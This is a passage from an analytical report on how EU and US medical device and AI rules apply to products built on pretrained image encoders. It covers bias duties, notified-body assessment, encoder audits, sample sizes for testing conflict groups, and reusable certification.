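The device maker's duties come closer to requiring a search for spurious features. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The provider must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them. If most images of collapsed lungs in an archive also show a chest drain, a detector trained on the archive may miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. That looks like a bias likely to affect health, even though the drain has nothing to do with race or sex.

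However, Article 10 covers data, and a model can inherit a spurious feature from its encoder. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, the downstream models reacted to yellow squares even though their own training images contained none. A device maker could examine its archive thoroughly and never find such a problem.

The duty might also cover the encoder's pretraining data. The Act defines training data as the data used to fit an AI system's parameters, and the detector's parameters include the encoder's. Read literally, this definition would make the device maker responsible for millions of images it has never seen. Even if the encoder were a general-purpose model, Annex XII would entitle the device maker only to a description of those images and how the supplier selected them.

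The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and suit the setting where people will use the product. However, a representative sample can still contain the link between drains and collapsed lungs. If the provider trains and tests on data from the intended setting, the Act presumes that it has met the setting requirement, but the provider must still examine the data for bias.

Some of these checks need sensitive information, such as patients' ethnic origin. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use it to detect bias when other data won't do. The Omnibus extended this permission to providers of other models, including encoders, but expressly created no duty to look for bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise describes the change as a wider legal basis. A company that uses this data must not let other parties access it, so a supplier might have to run a probe for race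 itself and pass on only the scores.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A hospital's new scanner arguably counts as such an inconsistency. But the article sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require results on the conflict group. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks but doesn't require companies to use them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

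Article 15 mentions pretrained components once, in a passage about attackers who tamper with them. If someone planted yellow squares in an encoder's training images to sabotage later products, the device maker would have to guard against this where appropriate. If the squares were there by accident, the maker would have only the general wording about resilience as guidance.

The Act's rules on risk management and instructions may do more to expose a known shortcut. Article 9 requires the provider to identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks to health. Research on the chest-drain shortcut has been published for years, so a company could hardly call it unforeseeable. An audit of the encoder can also make a risk foreseeable. Once a supplier has told a device maker that the encoder records scanner type, the device maker can't reasonably leave scanners out of its risk analysis.

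Article 13 requires the device maker's instructions to the hospital to describe known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups of people. A maker that knew its detector missed untreated patients would have to say so. This is the clearest duty to disclose a spurious feature in the supply chain from the encoder to the hospital, but it falls on the device maker, which may know less about the encoder than any other company in the chain.

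### Assessment by a notified body

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer determines the device's risk class, runs a quality management system and assembles technical documentation, including clinical evidence that the device is safe and works as intended. For most devices in the lowest class, the manufacturer can declare its own compliance. For other devices, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can add the CE mark and sell the device throughout the EU, where no agency clears devices as the FDA does in the US.

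A notified body usually has to assess software that supports a diagnosis, so it would have to assess the pneumothorax detector. The detector would then also be high-risk under the AI Act, which puts AI products that need this assessment under device law in that category. Software that analyses tissue slides falls under a parallel regulation for tests on samples from the body, and the AI Act treats it the same way.

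The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements, including those on data and robustness, as part of the ordinary medical device assessment, and the manufacturer keeps a single set of technical documentation for both laws. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of official guidance on how the laws apply together, adds that manufacturers can build the AI Act's controls into their existing quality systems as long as they fully meet the requirements of both.

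This gives somebody outside the company a reason to ask how it looked for biases. But an assessor may not ask about chest drains or embeddings, because the Act doesn't name them. The device maker's submission may also include little about the encoder. Article 53 gives the AI Office and national authorities access to the fuller documentation on a general-purpose model, but it doesn't mention notified bodies. By contrast, the master file that the FDA is considering would go directly to its reviewers.

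Under the Act, replacing the encoder after certification requires a new assessment if the company did not plan the change in the original assessment and the change affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A device maker that expects a repaired encoder could therefore describe the replacement in advance, but its tests would have to cover the conflict group, as with the FDA's change control plans.

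### The new dates and a proposed reform

Most of the duties on high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Omnibus postponed them, as Cooley, another law firm, sets out:

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | Screening job applicants | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products regulated under Annex I | Medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

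The law firm Cobalt explains that technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines were not ready. Under the Act, a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so a standard that called for testing on conflict groups would make up for much of the vague wording in Articles 10 and 15. Certain systems already on the market also have a grace period (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until August 2028, a new pneumothorax detector has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation but not the AI Act's rules on bias in data.

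The rules for medical devices could change before then. The Omnibus kept them in the high-risk category, but it also lets the Commission limit duties that device law already covers with equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify which duties to limit, and those it may choose from include duties on data, robustness and supplier agreements. It is debatable whether device law has an equivalent to Article 10's examination for bias, since legislators wrote the device law in 2017 to cover every kind of device.

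A separate proposal from December 2025 would go further and make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. It was still pending when Parliament and the Council reached their deal on the Omnibus in May 2026, and the law firm Taylor Wessing expected the overlap between the AI Act and the device rules to be settled mainly through this proposal. Legislators could carry it out by moving medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in that section, so its rules on biased data and supplier agreements would apply to device makers only if legislators wrote them into device law.

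### Screening job applicants without an outside assessor

Recruitment software is also high-risk, but its provider usually assesses the software itself. A company might use a language model's encoder to turn job applications into embeddings, then train a head on an employer's past hiring decisions. If the employer mostly hired men as engineers, the head can learn to favour applications that sound as if a man wrote them. Steed and colleagues found a similar pattern with biographies. Their model was more likely to recognise surgeons described as "he".

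The company might claim that its software only does preparatory work for a human decision, because systems limited to such work can fall outside the high-risk category. That argument will rarely work for software that ranks applicants, because under the Act a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

From December 2027, the company will have to examine its data for bias, write the technical documentation and test the software. It will then check its own compliance under a procedure called internal control, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. No notified body takes part. National authorities can later demand proof that the software complies, but by then employers may have used it to reject thousands of applicants.

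The supplier's duties depend on which model the encoder comes from. If it comes from an open-source language model that counts as general-purpose, the supplier may have to sign a written agreement with the recruitment company but not provide Article 53 documentation. If it comes from an older, more limited model, the supplier may have no duties to the company.

The company also has to register the software in an EU database. The entry must state the software's purpose, the data it uses and its basic logic, but it doesn't have to name the model the software is built on. So these entries, like FDA summaries, may not show which products share a flawed encoder.

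## What an encoder audit can add to a product's evidence

American and European regulators decide on the finished product, so an encoder audit can influence them only through the product's approval file. Suppose a manufacturer builds a product that helps pathologists find breast cancer in lymph-node slides. The manufacturer downloads a public pathology encoder, keeps it frozen and trains a head on 1,000 slides with cancer and 1,000 without. Hospital A supplied 900 of the slides with cancer and 100 of those without, and Hospital B supplied the rest. The hospitals use different makes of scanner, and an auditor has shown that the make can be identified from the encoder's output.

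A head trained on this archive could learn to treat the look of images from B's scanner as a sign of healthy tissue. Scanner make and diagnosis are as strongly linked here as in the worst case of the two-number model, where accuracy in the conflict group fell to 27%. The cancers scanned on B's make are the dangerous part of that group. They are 10% of the cancers in the archive, but all of the cancers at a new hospital that owns only that make.

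### The approval file, claim by claim

The US federal regulation *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* (eCFR) lists what the manufacturer of such a product must provide. The table pairs the regulation's main requirements with what an encoder audit could contribute.

| Part of the file | What the regulation requires | What the encoder audit adds | What the manufacturer still has to show |
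|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Specimen type, users and compatible scanners | Scanners to test before listing them | The product works with each one |
| Training data | Several sites and varied slide preparation | Differences between sites that the encoder records | How diagnoses are spread across the sites |
| Precision study | Agreement across operators, scanners and sites | Scanners most likely to disagree | The agreement itself |
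| Clinical study | Pathologists' accuracy with and without the product, with enough cases in relevant subsets | Subsets to fill | Accuracy in each subset |
| Label | Situations in which the product may fail | Possible warnings | Whether those failures occur |

The audit helps most with the risk analysis, which comes before any of these studies. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* connects the choice of performance metrics to the risk analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. For the lymph-node detector, the chain of events would start with the encoder recording the scanner. The head then counts B's scanner as evidence against cancer, the product misses a tumour, the pathologist trusts the product, and the patient goes untreated. An encoder audit establishes only the first link, but a manufacturer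 who didn't know about that link might not write down the chain. Once the chain is in the file, the metric to report is the miss rate for cancers on B's scanner.

The training data must come from several sites, but the requirement doesn't specify how the diagnoses are divided among them, so an archive with nearly all its cancers from one hospital could still comply. A reviewer who had read the encoder audit would know to ask for a count of diagnoses by scanner, which takes minutes to produce.

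The audit adds less to the precision study. The manufacturer has to test the product with several scanners anyway, and can scan the same slides on each. If a tumour's score falls when the slide moves from A's scanner to B's, the scanner must be responsible, because the tissue hasn't changed. A study that included both makes would expose this shortcut without help from the encoder's supplier. But rescanning can't change the dyes in a slide, so an audit finding about stains would be harder to replace.

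### How many conflict cases are enough?

Suppose the manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the product misses fewer than 1% of the cancers in the conflict group. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of finding no misses in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%,

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

so the manufacturer needs 299 cancers without a single miss. Because the group makes up 10% of cancers, a random sample has to include about 2,990 cancers to contain 299 from the group. Even then it would fall short about half the time, and a 95% chance of getting enough takes about 3,270. If only one slide in five shows cancer, 2,990 cancers means nearly 15,000 slides. A tester who knows that the scanner matters can simply pick 299 cancers scanned on B's make.

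| Miss rate to rule out | Cases selected from the group | Random cancers, if the group is 10% | Random cancers, if the group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 |
| 2% | 149 | 1,490 | 14,900 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 | 5,900 |

A smaller random test would be falsely reassuring. Only about 30 of 299 randomly chosen cancers would come from the conflict group, so even if the product missed none of the 299, its miss rate in that group could still be as high as 9.5%.

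The zero-miss rule can also reject good products. A product with a true miss rate of 0.5% in the group would complete 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time. The manufacturer could decide in advance to allow one miss, which raises the requirement to 473 cases, or two, which raises it to 628.

Random sampling has one advantage over selection: it puts an upper bound on the miss rate in any large group of cancers, even one nobody thought to check. If the product missed none of 2,990 random cancers, its overall miss rate would probably be below about 0.1%. In that case, no group containing a tenth of all cancers could have a miss rate much above 1%. The 299 selected cases provide a bound only for cancers on B's scanner, so they should supplement a random sample, not replace it.

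The two samples also need separate results. Suppose the conflict group makes up 10% of cancers, and the product misses 10% of the cancers in that group and 1% of the others. It would miss 1.9% overall, but 5.5% in a test set where half the cancers come from the conflict group. The selected cases should also come from several hospitals that own B's scanner, since 299 slides from one laboratory would mostly show how the product performs there.

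### The same encoder under 100 different heads

An encoder audit gives the same results for every product built on that encoder, even though the products can behave differently. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) trained 300 heads, 100 on each of three frozen encoders, to detect a DNA-repair fault in bowel cancers. They varied the random seeds, training settings and choice of hospitals, and also included six public models built on other encoders.

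The researchers then recoloured slides from 738 patients to imitate four staining conditions. For each model, they measured the gap between its best and worst AUC across these conditions and the reference staining. The gap ranged from 0.007 to 0.079 across all 306 models, so some of that spread may come from differences between encoders. More accurate models tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was only −0.28, so a manufacturer couldn't find the steadiest head by choosing the most accurate one.

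Changing the classifier head's training data can also fix a problem without changing the encoder, so an encoder audit would give the same result before and after the fix. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* compared seven networks on 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour. Even the best lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several institutions, but adding a few externally stained slides to the classifier's training data substantially reduced the drop.

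If the manufacturer fine-tunes the encoder, even the audit's description of the embedding no longer applies. The manufacturer can rerun the probes on the new weights, which takes little work if the auditor has published the code and test slides. In either case, the clinical study has to use the finished product.

### Watching for trouble after approval

The hazards in the audit report can also serve as triggers for monitoring. For the lymph-node detector, the obvious triggers are a new scanner, a new dye supplier or a software update that changes how the scanner compresses images.

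A hospital can detect a large failure without knowing the correct diagnoses. Suppose the product normally flags 20% of slides. It should flag about 100 of the first 500 slides after a scanner replacement, give or take 9. If the new scanner caused the product to miss 40% of the slides it would normally flag, the count would drop to about 60, far fewer than chance would explain. A change in the patients could also lower the count, so the next step would be for pathologists to recheck unflagged slides.

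This check is too crude to detect smaller failures. If the product lost 5% of its former flags, the count would drop from 100 to 95, which nobody would notice. Detecting that loss would require confirmed cancers from the new scanner, in the numbers given in the table above.

### What the audit report should state

Many suppliers publish a model card, a short document about what a model is for and how it performed. A manufacturer preparing an approval file needs more precise information. The entries below are invented.

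| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Digital fingerprint of the weights; image size, magnification and colour settings |
| Attributes tested | Scanner make, staining protocol, hospital |
| Attributes not tested | Fixation time, age of the slide, patient ancestry |
| Population | 4,000 lymph-node slides from 12 hospitals, none in the pretraining data |
| Method and its errors | Linear probe within each diagnosis; 2% false positives on shuffled labels; detects planted shifts of 0.3 standard deviations |
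| Failures found | Scanner make identified for 97% of slides; trial heads lose 15 points in the conflict group when 90% of cancers share a scanner |
| Void if | Weights or colour settings change; the manufacturer fine-tunes the encoder; the product uses other tissue or an untested scanner |

The version entry has to record the magnification and colour settings as well as the encoder's name, because different settings can change the embeddings even when the weights stay the same. For a robustness index, it also has to record how many neighbours the auditor counted, since that affects the score. Without those details, a manufacturer who got a different score couldn't tell whether the encoder had changed.

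A method's errors depend on the strength of the signal. In Cajas and colleagues' tests, a probe missed the weakest planted signal, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, but found a shift of 0.5 in every run. If a report includes only the result "no scanner signal found", readers can't tell how weak a signal the audit could have detected.

The findings should also be specific enough for a test to disprove them. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. "Trial heads lose 15 points when 90% of cancers share a scanner" meets this standard because another laboratory can train such heads and measure the loss. "The encoder shows some sensitivity to scanners" is too vague to test.

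### When an old audit stops being valid

An auditor who tested Phikon-v2 would have reported a very strong hospital signature. Filiot and colleagues have since fine-tuned that encoder for robustness and named the new version Phaet. A manufacturer who relied on the old report could reject Phaet for a fault that fine-tuning has reduced. It is more dangerous to trust a good report after an update has made the encoder worse.

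*Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* recommends fixing the encoder's version, the image preparation, the classifier and its thresholds before external testing. This is easy with a downloaded encoder but harder with a model that runs on the supplier's server. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* points out that change control plans depend on a documented update process, which suppliers of closed models often don't reveal.

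Developers can overlook changes that affect their results even when they control every file. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) studied 714 public machine-learning projects using a tool that reruns a step only if one of its listed inputs has changed. Across 38,083 recorded changes, the tool avoided 83.4% of reruns. But in 3.3% of the changes, it reused an old result even though the code or settings behind that result had changed. This happened at least once in 31% of the projects, and steps that evaluate models were the most exposed to this error.

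When the researchers automatically added each step's imported code to its list of inputs, the share of changes with an outdated result fell to 0.4%, and the tool still avoided 81.6% of reruns. These were public projects, not medical products, so the rates may differ in industry. In an encoder audit, software should likewise compile the list of conditions that void a report wherever possible, because people will forget some.

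### Who should do the audit?

A supplier knows its encoder best, but it has reasons to present it well and can do so by choosing which accurate results to publish. Ranked by Grisi and colleagues' margin, Virchow2 comes first of 20 encoders on Camelyon but fifth and seventh on the other two datasets, while Midnight-12k comes seventh on Camelyon and first on the other two. Either supplier could report only the datasets where its encoder ranks first. An independent auditor could prevent this selective reporting by announcing the datasets and attributes before testing, then publishing every result.

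A signature on an audit report isn't enough to show that the evidence is sound. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested nine ways evidence can go wrong, such as a team approving its own work or presenting results for an earlier version. A check for valid signatures blocked three of them. A check that also covered the signer's authority, the version, the context and the age of the result blocked eight, missing only an input that nobody had listed. Their system relies on authorised signers to report what they measured, so it can't detect a dishonest auditor.

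The auditor's access determines which tests are possible. An auditor who has only embeddings can't run seven of the 20 detectors in Cajas and colleagues' package, because those seven need the network's internals, examples of a suspected concept or additional trained models. OSCAR, the heatmap method from Achara and colleagues, needs labelled training data that the auditor can use to build a balanced comparison model.

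Access to the pretraining data matters because an encoder may do better on slides it has already seen. Of the 20 encoders in Grisi and colleagues' study, only GPFM is reported to have been trained on Camelyon, but some suppliers disclose only part of their data. The problem also affects products, because test data that are independent of the downstream training can still overlap with the pretraining data, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns. The paper found confirmed independent external validation in 173 of 705 studies (24.5%).

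A supplier that opens its model to an auditor bears the cost and the embarrassment, while the manufacturers that use the model get most of the benefit. Those manufacturers could ask for an audit in their supply agreements, or pay for one together. If ten companies each need the same 4,000 slides labelled by scanner and stain, sharing one set of labels would save nine rounds of labelling. The supplier could keep its weights and data confidential by having the auditor work on the supplier's servers, or by submitting the details in a master file.

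### Could a regulator certify an encoder once for every product?

The case for reusable certification is strongest for features that an encoder doesn't record. If a sensitive linear probe doesn't find a feature, that result applies to every linear head on the frozen encoder, whatever archive the manufacturer uses to train the head. One good test would therefore cover all such products, and small manufacturers would benefit most.

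Pathology products often don't meet those conditions. The encoder processes small patches, and the head combines thousands of them from each slide, so a faint signal can add up. Suppose a probe can identify the scanner from one patch 54% of the time, which corresponds to b = 0.1 in the two-number model. If the noise in 1,000 patches were independent, averaging them would raise b to 0.1 × √1,000 ≈ 3.2, enough to identify the scanner 99.9% of the time. Real patches from one slide share some of their noise, so the increase would be smaller, but a certificate based on single patches could still miss a strong signal in the whole slide.

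No current pathology encoder would be certified as free of a hospital signature. For all 20 encoders and on all three datasets, Grisi and colleagues found that the worst-placed tenth of patches were on average closer to patches of the wrong class from their own hospital than to patches of the right class from other hospitals. A regulator would have to choose a tolerable level of hospital signature, and what is tolerable depends on the customer's archive and how the product is used. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* gives an invented example in which one language model supports both a tool for drafting clinical letters and an assistant that helps patients judge their symptoms, and concludes that the two need different legal classification, evidence, oversight and change control.

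Assurance cases built from reusable modules allow an encoder audit to be reused without a general pass mark. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an assurance case as a structured argument linking a top claim, through smaller claims, to evidence, and reports that the FDA advocates such cases for medical devices. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes building them from reusable modules. A supplier's module could state how strongly one version of an encoder records which scanner was used, and the manufacturer would add a module on its own archive and another on its conflict-group results. The supplier's module would stay the same in every file, but the argument would be incomplete without the manufacturer's two.

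The other idea is to approve the test instead of the encoder. Under the FDA's *Qualification of Medical Device Development Tools* (2023), the agency can qualify a method of assessing devices for a stated "context of use". Reviewers should then accept the method in that context without re-examining its suitability. The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence, encourages companies to pool resources, and may reconsider a qualification if the basis for it changes. Qualification doesn't lower the standard a device must meet.

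A robustness benchmark might fit this programme, although its sponsor would have to show that an encoder's scores are reliable evidence about devices. Grisi and colleagues found that heads on encoders with larger margins lost less accuracy to a shortcut, which is a start. The FDA says that a tool for many types of device may need more evidence than a tool for one, so a sponsor would probably do better to begin with a narrow use, such as choosing which scanners to include in a precision study for lymph-node software. The FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* offers a less formal model. It contains peer-reviewed methods developed by the agency's laboratories. The FDA hasn't evaluated these methods for any particular context of use, so a manufacturer who relies on one still has to justify the choice.
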